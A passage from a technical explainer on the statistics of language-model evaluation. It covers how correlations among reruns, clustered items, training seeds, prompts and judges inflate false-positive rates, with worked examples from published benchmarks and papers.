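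The intraclass correlation (ICC) of the differences reached 0.95 for whether qwen3-coder's corrections were right, which gives a design effect of 12.4. It reached 0.78 for the length of Claude Sonnet's answers, so the 468 pairs carried about as much information as 45 independent ones. A 5% test that pooled all the pairs as if they were independent would have a false-positive rate of about 58% for qwen3-coder's corrections and 54% for Claude Sonnet's answer length. Lamberti originally tested individual runs but replaced those tests with an analysis of one average difference per program.

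The format probably produced such high correlations because its effect depended heavily on the program. In short files, the models found the flaws either way. In long files, some models often failed to locate the flaws, and the attached comments removed the need to search. Correctness rose by up to 83 points in one group of these files. Repeated runs on the same program mostly showed the same benefit or lack of benefit.

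These ICCs come from comparisons with a real average effect, whereas a false-positive rate is defined under a true null hypothesis. The ICCs still apply if the effect could average zero and vary as much between items. If two models have the same pass probability on every item, V_gap is zero and pooling their paired differences is harmless. A theoretically lossless change to the software that runs a model might come close to this. But the usual null hypothesis is only that two models are equally good on average, so each could still be better on different items.

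Estimating V_gap from a few runs requires subtracting the decoding noise left in the item averages, which is V_noise/m when both models have m runs. Wang tested this correction by drawing five answers per problem from the large MATH500 collection. Without it, the estimated data variance was off by about 70% even with 2,000 resampled problems. Adding items can't fix the error, because the leftover noise inflates every item's contribution.

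### Temperature and item difficulty

Temperature changes how the variance divides between items and runs. At temperatures near zero, answers hardly vary between runs, so σ_w² approaches zero and the ICC approaches 1. A higher temperature usually adds decoding noise and lowers the ICC. The LeetCode figures come from runs at a temperature of 0.3, and Zhou and colleagues note that studies which give a model several attempts at a programming problem commonly use 0.6 to 1.0. At those temperatures, pooling five runs would probably produce fewer than 33% false positives and the gain from reruns would probably exceed 14%, but their data aren't enough to estimate either difference.

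Wang compared two temperatures on CRUXEval, a benchmark of reasoning about code. Most of the noise in the paired comparisons was data noise at temperature 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, but the total was about the same. A test with one run per item would therefore have had a similar standard error at both temperatures. When the two kinds of noise are equal, the ICC of differences is 0.5 and pooling five runs gives a false-positive rate of 26%, so the rate would be above 26% at temperature 0.2 and below 26% at 0.8.

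The ICC depends on more than the temperature setting. The judges that Zhang and Martinez tested at 0.7 were about as consistent across runs as the programming models at 0.3, possibly because a yes-or-no verdict leaves less room for variation than a whole program. The inference software also affects the ICC. Wang found that Llama models on one popular inference system gave more deterministic answers than expected, probably because of faulty settings, and had more data noise as a result.

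Item difficulty affects the ICC because an item adds the most decoding noise when the model passes it half the time, and hardly any when the model nearly always passes or fails it. Two benchmarks on which a model scores 50% can therefore have very different ICCs, as in these four theoretical cases.

| Pass probabilities across items | ICC | Most that reruns can narrow an interval | False-positive rate, 5 pooled runs |
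|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on every item | 0 | No limit | 5% |
| Spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 0.33 | 42% | 20% |
| U-shaped, with most items near 0% or 100% | 0.50 | 29% | 26% |
| 0% on half the items, 100% on the rest | 1 | 0% | 38% |

Wang uses the U-shaped distribution to explain why the variance of a paired difference is so often close to the variance of one model's score. For a model with mean accuracy p, the pass probabilities across items follow a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p. The average decoding variance is then p(1 − p)/2, half the variance of a single score. If two models have the same pass probability on every item, their difference has twice that decoding variance, or p(1 − p). The LeetCode problems were more polarised than this for every model, since all the ICCs with the detailed prompt exceeded 0.5.

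Other benchmarks can have many more items that pass on some runs and fail on others. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times on MMLU-Pro, also at a temperature of 0.3, and only 47% of the questions got the same result every time. Part of the difference from LeetCode's 80% comes from the number of runs, since a result is more likely to change at least once in ten runs than in five.

An item's difficulty depends on the model, so the ICC can differ greatly between models on the same items. On LeetCode, the four models that passed more than 80% of their runs had ICCs of 0.59 to 0.66, while the three weakest had ICCs of 0.87 to 0.95. Wang grouped models by accuracy and found the opposite tendency, with more polarised pass rates in the stronger groups. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to the ICC.

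Asking the model how difficult an item is doesn't solve the problem either. Zhang and Martinez had their judges rate each item's difficulty from 1 to 5. Accounting for these ratings removed at most 35% of the excess variance, and less than 15% for four of the six judges with usable data.

A small pilot is enough to estimate the ICC. Zhou and colleagues estimated it from two or three runs on half of their problems and compared the result with the ICC for the other half. The average error was 0.09 to 0.11. Using all five runs reduced it only to 0.08, because most of that error came from how the problems were split.

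## Items that share a passage, template or subject

Scores from different items can be correlated even when each item has only one run. Reading-comprehension benchmarks have several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage will probably get several of them wrong. Other benchmarks contain one question translated into many languages, or one template filled with different names and numbers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes that the prompts in safety tests come from a modest number of templates and paraphrase families.

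A cluster is a group of scores that share a source of variation. The design effect is again 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, with m now the number of items in a cluster. At an ICC of 0.1, it is 1.9 for clusters of 10 items and 3.4 for clusters of 25. If a nominal 5% test of one model's score ignored the clusters, its false-positive rate would be about 16% with clusters of 10 and 29% with clusters of 25.

### Miller's clustered standard error

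Real clusters differ in size, and the correlation may be stronger in some than in others. Miller therefore recommended a formula from the social sciences that assumes neither equal sizes nor a common correlation:

SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) × Σ_c Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)

SE₀ is the naive standard error, n is the number of items, s_ic is the score on item i of cluster c, and s̄ is the mean of all scores. Each product multiplies the deviations from s̄ of two different items in the same cluster, as in a covariance. The two inner sums add the products for all pairs in a cluster, and the outer sum adds the totals for all clusters. Dividing by n² turns the variance of a total into the variance of a mean. The formula leaves out pairs from different clusters because clusters are assumed to be independent.

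If items in a cluster are uncorrelated, the products of their deviations cancel on average, leaving the naive standard error. If they always get the same score, each cluster counts as a single observation. A shorter calculation, which gives almost the same variance, subtracts the overall mean from every score, adds up the deviations in each cluster, squares these totals, adds up the squares and divides by n².

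Suppose model A's scores in the table of four items and three runs came instead from four passages with three questions each. The mean is 0.67, and the deviations from it add up to 1, 0, 1 and −2 in the four passages. The squares of these totals add up to 6, so the clustered standard error is √(6/144) = 0.204. Averaging each row first gave 0.236. The clustered result is 13% lower because the formula doesn't correct for estimating the mean from the same four clusters. With hundreds of clusters, this difference is negligible.

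Miller applied the formula to Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. The last column gives the false-positive rate of a test that uses the naive standard error to check whether one model's score equals a target.

| Benchmark | Clusters | Naive standard error (points) | Clustered standard error (points) | False-positive rate of a nominal 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 588 passages, 9,622 questions | 0.44 | 1.34 | 52% |
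| MGSM | 250 maths problems in several languages, 2,500 questions | 0.86 | 1.62 | 30% |
| RACE-H | 1,045 passages, 3,498 questions | 0.46 | 0.51 | 7% |

On DROP, the clustered standard error is three times the naive one. If all clusters in a benchmark were the same size, these figures would imply an ICC of about 0.5 for DROP, 0.3 for MGSM and 0.1 for RACE-H. Ignoring clusters does little harm on RACE-H because its ICC is low and it has only about three questions per passage, compared with 16 for DROP. Miller concluded that the confidence intervals for reading-comprehension benchmarks in Meta's Llama 3 report were probably too narrow.

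To compare two models, an analyst applies the same formula to their item-by-item differences. A passage then adds variance only if it suits one model better than the other. The formula also covers reruns of an item, because they belong to the same passage.

Ailem and colleagues found in 2024 that accounting for correlations between items can change the ranking of models. Later that year, Miller gave testers a simple formula for including these correlations in a significance test, and researchers soon began to examine where it works.

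### Why small benchmarks fare worst

The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent quantities is approximately normally distributed. With clustered items, the independent quantities are the clusters, and a small benchmark may have only a few. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated such benchmarks in four steps:

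1. Draw the model's overall accuracy θ evenly from 0 to 1.
2. Draw a number d from an exponential distribution with mean 1. A small d makes passages differ greatly.
3. Draw the model's accuracy on each passage from a beta distribution with parameters dθ and d(1 − θ), which has mean θ.
4. Score each question 1 with the probability for its passage, and 0 otherwise.

In this model the ICC is 1/(1 + d), which averages about 0.6, so the simulated questions are slightly more clustered than those in DROP and much more clustered than those in MGSM or RACE-H.

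Bowyer and colleagues generated 200 datasets with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for each of 100 values of θ, and measured coverage, the share of intervals that contain θ. They tested CLT, bootstrap and Bayesian intervals, each in a version that ignored clusters and a version that allowed for them. They also tested the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals, two standard methods for independent right-or-wrong scores. Only the Bayesian interval that allowed for clusters had the right coverage at every size. Miller's formula and the clustered bootstrap both had the wrong coverage on small datasets.

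CLT and bootstrap intervals contain a model's true pass rate θ too rarely on small benchmarks, partly because the model often gets every question right or every question wrong. Every deviation from the mean is then zero, so the intervals have zero width and cannot contain θ. If θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 and the questions are independent, all answers are right or all are wrong in 2/(N + 1) of datasets with N questions. Coverage therefore can't exceed 50% with three questions, 82% with ten or 94% with thirty, whatever the nominal level. Clustering lowers these limits because it makes such results more likely. The clustered standard error is also zero if the model has the same pass rate on every passage, even when that rate is 50%.

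*ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark about Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, gives the example of a model that gets none of 80 questions right. The bootstrap interval for its accuracy runs from 0% to 0%. But the questions come from 24 provinces, and if each province counts as one observation, the model's true accuracy could be as high as 14.2%.

Intervals can also be too narrow when scores are mixed, because a few cluster totals give a poor estimate of the variance. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of analytical tasks built around 15 cases, reports a simulation of this problem. Nominal 95% bootstrap intervals, computed by resampling whole cases, covered the true value 91% of the time with 12 cases and 92% with 15. A test based on such an interval would have a false-positive rate of 8% to 9%.

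The Bayesian interval did well partly because it assumes the same distributions for θ and d that generated the data, which guarantees the right coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues also generated data with other distributions of θ and with accuracy fixed at 50%, 80% or 95%, and coverage stayed close to ideal. But they still drew d from the distribution the method assumes, so the simulation does not show how the interval performs when clustering is consistently weaker or stronger. The simulation also covers only one model's accuracy, not a paired comparison of two models on clustered questions.

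### Templates, provinces and shared answers

Templates can create much stronger correlations than passages. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of maintenance advice for industrial equipment, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Across 30 language models, the ICC within rules was 0.87 to 0.91, which gives a design effect of about 40. Its more than 5,000 questions therefore contain about as much information as 130 independent ones. At 75% accuracy, accounting for this correlation increases the 95% margin of error from 1.2 points to 7.5.

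*DiagnosticIQ* concludes that three leading models within a point of each other are not statistically separable, but the 7.5-point margin applies to a single model's accuracy. Comparing models requires the ICC of the differences between their scores, which may be much lower.

In *ViAdminShift*, questions about wards from one former province share both the old province and the new one. The researchers first tested effects as if all wards were independent. When they resampled whole provinces instead, ten effects were no longer supported, and 18 more failed a second test designed for clustered data. The decisions for which the researchers had set criteria in advance all stayed the same.

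In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, Bodner (2026) measured the false-positive rate on real results. Bodner tested ways to improve models that choose one option from a list, and treated items with the same correct option as a cluster. To create a true null hypothesis, Bodner gave each cluster's measured effect a random sign, so that the effects averaged zero but still differed between clusters. Nominal 5% tests that treated items as independent rejected the null 38% to 46% of the time. Resampling whole clusters reduced this to 8.5% to 8.8% with 8 to 25 clusters, and to 5.9% with 49 or more.

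The random signs exaggerate the problem somewhat. If a method helps every cluster by 7 points, random signs turn this constant gain into a 14-point difference between some clusters and others. But clustering also affected the study's actual findings. Of 25 tests that passed in the first four rounds of experiments, Bodner kept only 15 as confirmed, mostly because the others passed only when the analysis resampled single items.

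### Fourteen subjects and a tiny correlation

Subjects are much larger clusters than passages or templates. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) studied the ten models with the highest MMLU-Pro scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights. The benchmark has 12,032 items in 14 subjects, an average of 859 per subject. Kotawala compared the nine pairs of adjacent models in the ranking and estimated the ICC of each pair's item-by-item differences within subjects.

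Kotawala calls a pair resolved if the gap is at least 2.80 standard errors, which is stricter than the usual test for significance. If the true gap were exactly that large, a 5% test would detect it 80% of the time. The last two columns below follow from the sample sizes Kotawala calculated for resolving each gap.

| Ranks | Gap (points) | Correlation of the two models' scores | ICC of differences | Design effect | Gap ÷ naive standard error | Gap ÷ clustered standard error |
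|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.18 | 0.92 | 0.0004 | 1.37 | 7.46 | 6.37 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.73 | 0.93 | −0.0003 | 1.00 | 11.02 | 11.02 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.0002 | 1.19 | 1.66 | 1.52 |
| 4 and 5 | 6.61 | 0.46 | 0.036 | 31.5 | 14.77 | 2.63 |
| 5 and 6 | 1.88 | 0.45 | 0.0067 | 6.74 | 4.04 | 1.56 |
| 6 and 7 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.012 | 11.5 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 7 and 8 | 0.91 | 0.90 | −0.0002 | 1.00 | 4.52 | 4.52 |
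| 8 and 9 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.0010 | 1.88 | 2.69 | 1.96 |
| 9 and 10 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.0029 | 3.52 | 0.55 | 0.29 |

The median ICC is 0.001, but the median design effect is 1.88. Each item shares its subject with 858 others on average, and 858 correlations of 0.001 add up to 0.86, almost as much as the 1 contributed by the item's own variance. If the subjects are a random sample, a paired test that ignored them would have a false-positive rate of about 15% at the median design effect and 73% at a design effect of 31.5.

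For the models ranked 4 and 5, an ICC of 0.036 corresponds to a gap that varies from subject to subject with a standard deviation of about 9.3 points. Averaging over 14 subjects leaves a standard error of about 9.3/√14 = 2.5 points, compared with a naive standard error of 0.4 points. Adding more questions in the same subjects would hardly reduce the 2.5-point standard error.

Clustering by subject raises the number of unresolved pairs from four to six, adding ranks 4–5 and 5–6. By the usual threshold of 1.96, three gaps were not significant before the correction, and the gap between ranks 5 and 6 is no longer significant after it. The gap between ranks 8 and 9 falls almost exactly on the threshold. The gap between ranks 4 and 5 remains significant, although it has by far the largest design effect.

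The pairs fall into two distinct groups, which the median doesn't show. The four pairs with score correlations below 0.6 also have the four largest ICCs, from 0.0029 to 0.036, while the other five have ICCs of 0.001 or less. The top four models all have "calme" in their names and are probably close relatives, with similar strengths across subjects. Subject clustering therefore matters mainly when the two models are unrelated.

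### Strata or sampled clusters

Kotawala's correction treats the 14 subjects as a sample from a larger population of subjects. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue that whether this is appropriate depends on how researchers collected the data. Clustered standard errors are appropriate if they first sampled clusters from a larger population and then sampled units within them. They are also appropriate if an experiment assigns whole clusters to a treatment, but this doesn't apply to a paired comparison, where both models answer every item. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, also recommends clustering on the unit of randomization, such as the passage.

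A stratum, unlike a sampled cluster, is a group that every repetition of the benchmark would include in the same proportion. In MGSM, each of the 250 maths problems forms a sampled cluster with its translations, because the problems represent many others. The languages are strata if the claim covers only those languages.

MMLU-Pro's subjects look more like strata. One of the 14 is called "other", which suggests a scheme for sorting questions rather than a sample of subjects. If a new edition would draw new questions from the same 14 subjects, a model's advantage in law is a fixed part of its expected score. Only the variation within subjects then counts as sampling error, and the variance of the gap is about (1 − ICC) times the naive variance. For ranks 4 and 5, the gap would be 15.0 standard errors instead of 2.63, and the number of unresolved pairs would return to four.

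Abadie and colleagues show that clustering standard errors unnecessarily can make confidence intervals far too wide. They simulated a population of 100 clusters in which a treatment raised the outcome by 1 in half the clusters and lowered it by 1 in the other half, so the average effect was zero. They then sampled people at random from the whole population, which gave them about 1,000 from each cluster. The clustered standard error was more than ten times the ordinary one, even though the ordinary 95% intervals had accurate coverage. Abadie and colleagues conclude that the data alone cannot determine whether to cluster. A design effect of 31.5 is therefore not enough reason to cluster by subject, since it shows only that clustering would change the standard error.

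The answer again depends on the claim. Someone who cites MMLU-Pro as evidence of a model's general knowledge probably means more than these 14 subjects. For that claim the subjects are a sample, though not a random one, and the clustered figure is closer to the truth. *ViAdminShift* is an intermediate case because it covers a large share of the 63 provinces Vietnam had before the reform. The usual clustered formula assumes that the benchmark contains only a small fraction of all clusters, so it is probably somewhat too cautious there.

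Clusters can also be nested. The reading benchmark SQuAD 2.0 has 11,873 development questions on 1,204 paragraphs from 35 articles. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) points out that paragraphs from one article may not be independent. For a claim about new articles, the articles are the clusters, so there are only 35. The paper also found that the intraclass correlation (ICC) within paragraphs depends on the scoring. A model's raw score for whether a question was unanswerable had an ICC of about zero, but a 0/1 indicator for the highest tenth of these scores had an ICC of 0.064. An analyst should therefore estimate the ICC from the scores the test will use.

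### How much fourteen subjects can show

Even if the subjects are a sample, 14 of them give only a rough estimate of how much subjects vary. If the gaps in individual subjects are normally distributed, the 95% interval for their variance runs from about 0.5 to 2.6 times the estimate. Small design effects may also be due to chance. If items in a subject were uncorrelated, 14 groups would still produce a design effect above roughly 1.7 about 5% of the time, and the median of 1.88 is only slightly above that threshold. Kotawala also replaces negative ICCs with zero, so errors can push the design effect above 1 but not below it.

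Because there are only 14 subjects, Kotawala ran two checks. The first resampled the subjects 1,000 times and recalculated the ICCs. Six pairs were unresolved in 55% of the resamples, five in 45%, and the original four in only one resample. The second check left out one subject at a time. Six pairs stayed unresolved in 11 of the 14 cases, and five did when the omitted subject was health, law or psychology.

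These checks support the change for ranks 5 and 6, which were unresolved in 99.7% of the resamples, better than the change for ranks 4 and 5, which were unresolved in only 55%. The resampling kept each pair's overall gap fixed, so it leaves out part of the uncertainty. The *DMAIC-Bench* simulation also suggests that bootstrap intervals from so few clusters are slightly too narrow. Neither check resolves the objection about strata, because resampling subjects already assumes that another benchmark could have different subjects.

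Kotawala also tried other ways of grouping the items. Random groups had ICCs near zero and left four pairs unresolved, as expected. Splitting each subject into two halves left five pairs unresolved. The two halves of a subject remain correlated, but the analysis treats them as independent, so this result is not evidence of weaker clustering. For ranks 4 and 5, halving the cluster size lowers the design effect from 31.5 to about 16, which is enough for the pair to count as resolved.

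Dividing the items into four difficulty groups gave the most extreme result, with a median ICC of 0.019 and all nine pairs unresolved. Kotawala formed these groups from the ten models' average scores on each item, so they were not sampled as clusters, and any new benchmark divided the same way would again have a quarter of its items in each. The groups also depend on the scores under test. Two models cannot differ on an item that all ten passed, so sorting items by average score puts many zero differences in one group and creates correlation within it. Kotawala describes the whole analysis as a sensitivity test rather than a certification. The difficulty groups should not count towards the analysis's range of five to nine unresolved pairs.

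## Training seeds, prompts and judges shared by all items

A training seed, a prompt wording or a judge can shift the scores on all of a benchmark's items, whereas a subject affects only some of them. A bad training run may lower a model's scores by a point across the whole benchmark, and a lenient judge raises every score. All the scores that share such a factor form one cluster as large as the benchmark, so even a tiny correlation between them matters.

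### Why more items do not remove seed variance

If a developer trains S models with one recipe and scores them all on the same N items, the mean score averages over N item shifts, with variance σ_b², but only S seed shifts, with variance σ_s². With σ_r² for the item-by-seed interaction and decoding noise together, the variance of the mean is again

Var(mean) = σ_b²/N + σ_s²/S + σ_r²/(NS)

Only more seeds reduce the middle term. The formula also applies to prompts or judges in place of seeds.

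If two recipes are compared on a fixed set of items, the item term disappears. The seed shifts do not cancel, because each trained model belongs to only one recipe. With σ_p² for the residual variance of a paired difference on one item, the variance of the gap is

Var(gap) = 2σ_s²/S + σ_p²/(NS)

In an invented example, two recipes have three training seeds each, and all six models answer the same 1,000 items. The seed shifts have a standard deviation of one percentage point, and σ_p² is 0.20. The seed term is 2 × 0.01²/3 = 0.000067, and the residual term is 0.20/3,000, also 0.000067. An analyst who pairs the models by seed number and pools the 3,000 differences as if they were independent gets a variance estimate almost equal to the residual term alone. The true variance is twice as large, so a nominal 5% test has a false-positive rate of about 17%.

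| Items | Pooled standard error (points) | True standard error (points) | False-positive rate of a nominal 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.58 | 2.71 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 1.15 | 17% |
| 10,000 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 55% |

Pooling does little harm with 100 items, because the items contribute far more noise than the seeds. With 10,000 items, the pooled test rejects a true null hypothesis more than half the time, because the pooled standard error approaches zero as items are added, while the true one never falls below 0.82 points.

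### What three seeds can show

The simplest valid analysis reduces each trained model to its mean score and compares three means with three others. Estimating the seed variance from these six means leaves four degrees of freedom, which raises the threshold for a t-test from 1.96 standard errors to 2.78. In the example with 1,000 items, the gap would typically have to reach 3.2 points to be significant, twice the 1.6 points the pooled test requires. The valid test would detect a true gap of 3 points only about half the time. An analyst who computed the right standard error but kept the threshold of 1.96 would still have a false-positive rate of 12%.

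Permutation tests don't assume a normal distribution, but with three seeds per recipe they can't reach significance at the 5% level. There are 20 ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. If the test instead flips the signs of three paired differences, the smallest is 2/8, or 0.25. This paired test needs at least six seeds per recipe to reach the 5% level.

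Researchers disagree about whether to run formal significance tests on results from three seeds. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares ways of selecting training data, using 36 models trained from scratch with three seeds per setting. It presents the results as descriptive observations, although a t-test gives p-values below 0.005. *Phantom Gains* (2026), which studies models trained on their own answers, reports the spread across three seeds but no pooled p-value.

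*Phantom Gains* shows why a single run can mislead. One method, which trains a model on the answers that most of its own attempts agree on, would have seemed to help if only the first of three seeds had been run. On the same 175 problems, the model from that seed learned to solve 20 more and lost the ability to solve 11. The model from the second seed gained 19 and lost 29, and the model from the third gained 18 and lost 24.

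### How much scores vary between training seeds

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek. They spent weeks interpreting differences between training recipes before retraining one recipe with different seeds. The seed affected only the initial values of the added weights and the order of the training data. On the same 1,000 items, with no randomness in decoding, the three models trained with this recipe scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This 7.7-point range was larger than every difference they had been interpreting.

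The standard deviation across the three runs was 4.4 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the sampling error from the choice of items at ±3.4 points, which means a standard error of about 1.7 if that is a 95% margin. Using the seed standard deviation of 4.4, they calculated that 90% power would require about 11 seeds per recipe to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points, both of which were beyond their budget. The one accuracy effect they kept, a difference of 6.9 points, came from comparing 15 separately trained models.

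Three runs are also too few to estimate the seed variance itself precisely. The 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points, and it assumes a normal distribution, which these scores show little sign of. Two runs have nearly the same score, while the third failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of items, compared with 3% and 10% for the others. This looks more like an occasional failure than steady variation between runs. The same three models wrote reasoning texts of similar length, typically 132 to 152 words, so a training recipe can have a large seed variance on one measure and a small one on another.

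*Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) reports seed standard deviations of 0.62 to 0.97 points on chrF++, a measure of how closely generated text matches a reference. Resampling items gave 95% intervals for a single model's score that were 1.7 to 2.0 points wide, equivalent to a standard error of 0.4 to 0.5. Paired tests on items found one small model worse than two others and a larger model slightly better than a smaller one. Intervals based on seeds were wider and supported none of these differences on chrF++.

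Training seeds do not always matter this much. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) examines how language models learn certain noun phrases, using three seeds and 3,264 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and training setup. On a learning score from 0 to 1, the best and worst seeds typically differed by 0.02, but in a tenth of the combinations they differed by at least 0.16. Seed variance measured on one training recipe or measure is therefore a poor estimate of seed variance on another.

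### Many seeds, or one published model

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, treat the training seed as the unit of replication. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training reinforces those that receive a reward. In some runs, a coin toss decided the reward. They evaluated most arithmetic runs on the same 200 questions and point out that these do not provide 200 independent training seeds.

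With random rewards, eight training runs from one OLMo 2 checkpoint, which started at 13.5% accuracy, ended at 2.5%, 5%, 16%, 17.5%, 59%, 67.5%, 77% and 77.5%. The average gain was 26.8 points. Pooling all 1,600 scores as if they were independent would give a standard error of 1.2 points, but the spread across seeds gives 11.7. The gain is therefore 2.3 standard errors, just below the significance threshold of 2.36 for eight runs. With correct rewards, four runs from the same checkpoint all ended between 98.5% and 100%, so the choice of reward can change the seed variance.

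To compare two kinds of training, Mao and colleagues pair runs with the same seed number, add up the differences in score, and check how often randomly flipping the signs of those differences gives a total at least as large. The test needs no assumption about how strongly items are correlated, because each run contributes only one number. It assumes that the two runs in a pair are interchangeable under the null hypothesis. Equal average scores do not guarantee this, so a significant result might partly reflect a difference in how the runs vary.

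A significant result supports a claim about how this training affects this checkpoint on these questions, but not on new ones, because the test does not treat the questions as a sample. Mao and colleagues also chose most of their analyses after seeing results, and their correction for multiple tests covers only the tests they list. Eight seeds also leave much uncertainty about rare successes. If none of the eight runs succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 37%.

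*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) also treats the training run as the unit of replication. Checkpoints saved during one run share its seed, so the paper analyzes them as repeated measurements of that run, using either a random intercept for each run or standard errors clustered by run.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALGUARD*, compared RealGuard, a model that detects harmful requests and responses, with an earlier model called GuardReasoner. They trained RealGuard with three seeds at each of three sizes, but used only one published GuardReasoner checkpoint per size. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of harmful cases a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. They then used a one-sample t-test to check whether RealGuard's average F1 over seeds differed from GuardReasoner's score, which they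 treated as a fixed number.

| Model size | RealGuard's lead in mean F1 (points) | 95% interval | t with 2 degrees of freedom | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 1.21 | 0.80 to 1.62 | 12.6 | 0.012 |
| 3 billion parameters | 1.76 | 1.28 to 2.25 | 15.6 | 0.012 |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.96 | 0.67 to 1.25 | 14.1 | 0.012 |

This is good evidence, under the test assumptions that Liu and colleagues state, that RealGuard's training on average produces a model that beats these particular GuardReasoner checkpoints on these benchmarks. That is what someone replacing a deployed checkpoint wants to know. But it doesn't establish that RealGuard's training recipe is better than GuardReasoner's, because another GuardReasoner training run would have produced a different score.

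The difference between these claims can be large. Suppose two independently trained recipes have the same expected score and the same seed variance σ_s², and the new recipe has three runs while the other has one. The true variance of the gap is σ_s²/3 + σ_s², but the one-sample test includes only σ_s²/3, a quarter of the total. As a test of the two recipes, it has a false-positive rate of about 16%. The rate rises with more runs of the new recipe, reaching about 51% with ten.

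RealGuard's leads are large relative to its seed variance. If new GuardReasoner runs varied as much as RealGuard's and independently of them, the t-values would halve and the corrected p-values would rise to 0.048. This check is rough because Liu and colleagues started RealGuard's training from the GuardReasoner checkpoints, so a lucky GuardReasoner run might have helped RealGuard too. The three seeds vary only the additional training, so they don't measure how RealGuard would perform from a different starting checkpoint.

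### Prompts and judges as shared factors

Evaluations of finished models need no training seeds, but they still depend on the prompt and often on a language model that acts as judge. For N items, V prompt wordings and M judges in a crossed design, the main terms of Messing's variance formula are

Var(mean) = σ_item²/N + σ_prompt²/V + σ_judge²/M + σ_item×prompt²/(NV) + σ_item×judge²/(NM) + σ_prompt×judge²/(VM) + σ_r²/(NVM)

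Messing's full version also includes temperature and repeated runs. The terms for prompts, judges and their interaction do not contain N, the number of items, so adding items to the benchmark does not reduce them.

Messing applied the formula to AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether models respond safely to hazardous requests. Three judges rated 141 responses from four models. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the mean score, the interaction between judges and items for 16.7%, and the interaction between judges and prompts for 12.4%. Prompt wording contributed less than 0.5%. At least 56% of the variance, from judges and their interaction with prompts, would remain however many items were added, so adding items could lower the standard error by no more than about a quarter. Messing projects that using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each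 would lower the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost.

MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions, needs no judge because it has an answer key. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in MMLU results, and the three terms involving prompts for only 2.7%. Accuracy varied from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. But Messing had excluded a fifth wording, which led to many cut-off responses because it lacked the instruction to answer with a letter. Including it and marking those responses wrong would have raised the prompt share of the variance to 70%. The prompt variance therefore depends heavily on which wordings an analyst treats as interchangeable.

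In the safety study and another on political ideology, the naive standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that accounted for prompts and judges. If the corrected standard errors are right, a nominal 5% test of a mean score against a target would have a false-positive rate of 36% to 56%. They allow for judges the studies didn't use, so they are too large for a claim about a fixed panel of judges.

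Messing also used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Three judges scored 4,676 of these matches with five prompt wordings, and the target was the average result across all 15 combinations of judge and prompt. Naive 95% intervals from a single combination had reasonable coverage with 100 matches but contained the target only 78% of the time with 2,000. Adding matches narrowed the interval around that combination's average, which differed from the target. If each match counts as a win or loss, differences between the combinations' averages and the target with a standard deviation of only about 1.4 percentage points would explain the drop.

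### When a prompt or judge favours one model

When the same judge scores two models with equal leniency, the leniency cancels out of the comparison. The comparison is still affected by the interaction, which is the extent to which a particular judge or prompt favours one model over another.

Messing estimated such an interaction for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. Each model works through a harness, the software that supplies its instructions and tools. Messing treats harnesses as a kind of prompt. Across 17 models and six harnesses, the interaction between model and harness had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. When two models are compared under one harness, this interaction alone gives the difference between their scores a standard error of about 5 points (3.5 × √2), however many tasks there are. The leaderboard's intervals include only variation between reruns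 of the same tasks, and they don't overlap for four of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. After Messing included variation between tasks and harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

Messing's formula leaves out the corresponding interaction between models and judges. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured it with about 350,000 judgments. Nine judges gave scores from 0 to 5 to the answers of up to 59 systems, each a language model with a particular prompt configuration. For two systems compared on the same N items by the same M judges, with one run each, the variance of the gap is

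Var(gap) = 2 × [σ_system×item²/N + σ_system×judge²/M + σ_r²/(NM)]

The system-by-judge variance is divided by the number of judges but not by the number of items. On questions from MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended conversation, two systems scored by one judge had to differ by 0.63 points for significance with 30 items and by 0.54 with 80. Anand's variance estimates imply that even with unlimited items, the threshold would fall only to just under 0.5. Adding a second judge while keeping 30 items would lower the threshold to about the same level.

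Anand also found that averaging several judges reduces the interaction about as much as the formula predicts. Across random groups of two and three judges, the observed variance was 0.93 to 1.11 times the predicted variance. But the judges need to be different models. Using the same judge through another provider adds almost no independent information, since it produced only 1.4% to 5.0% as much disagreement as using a different current model.

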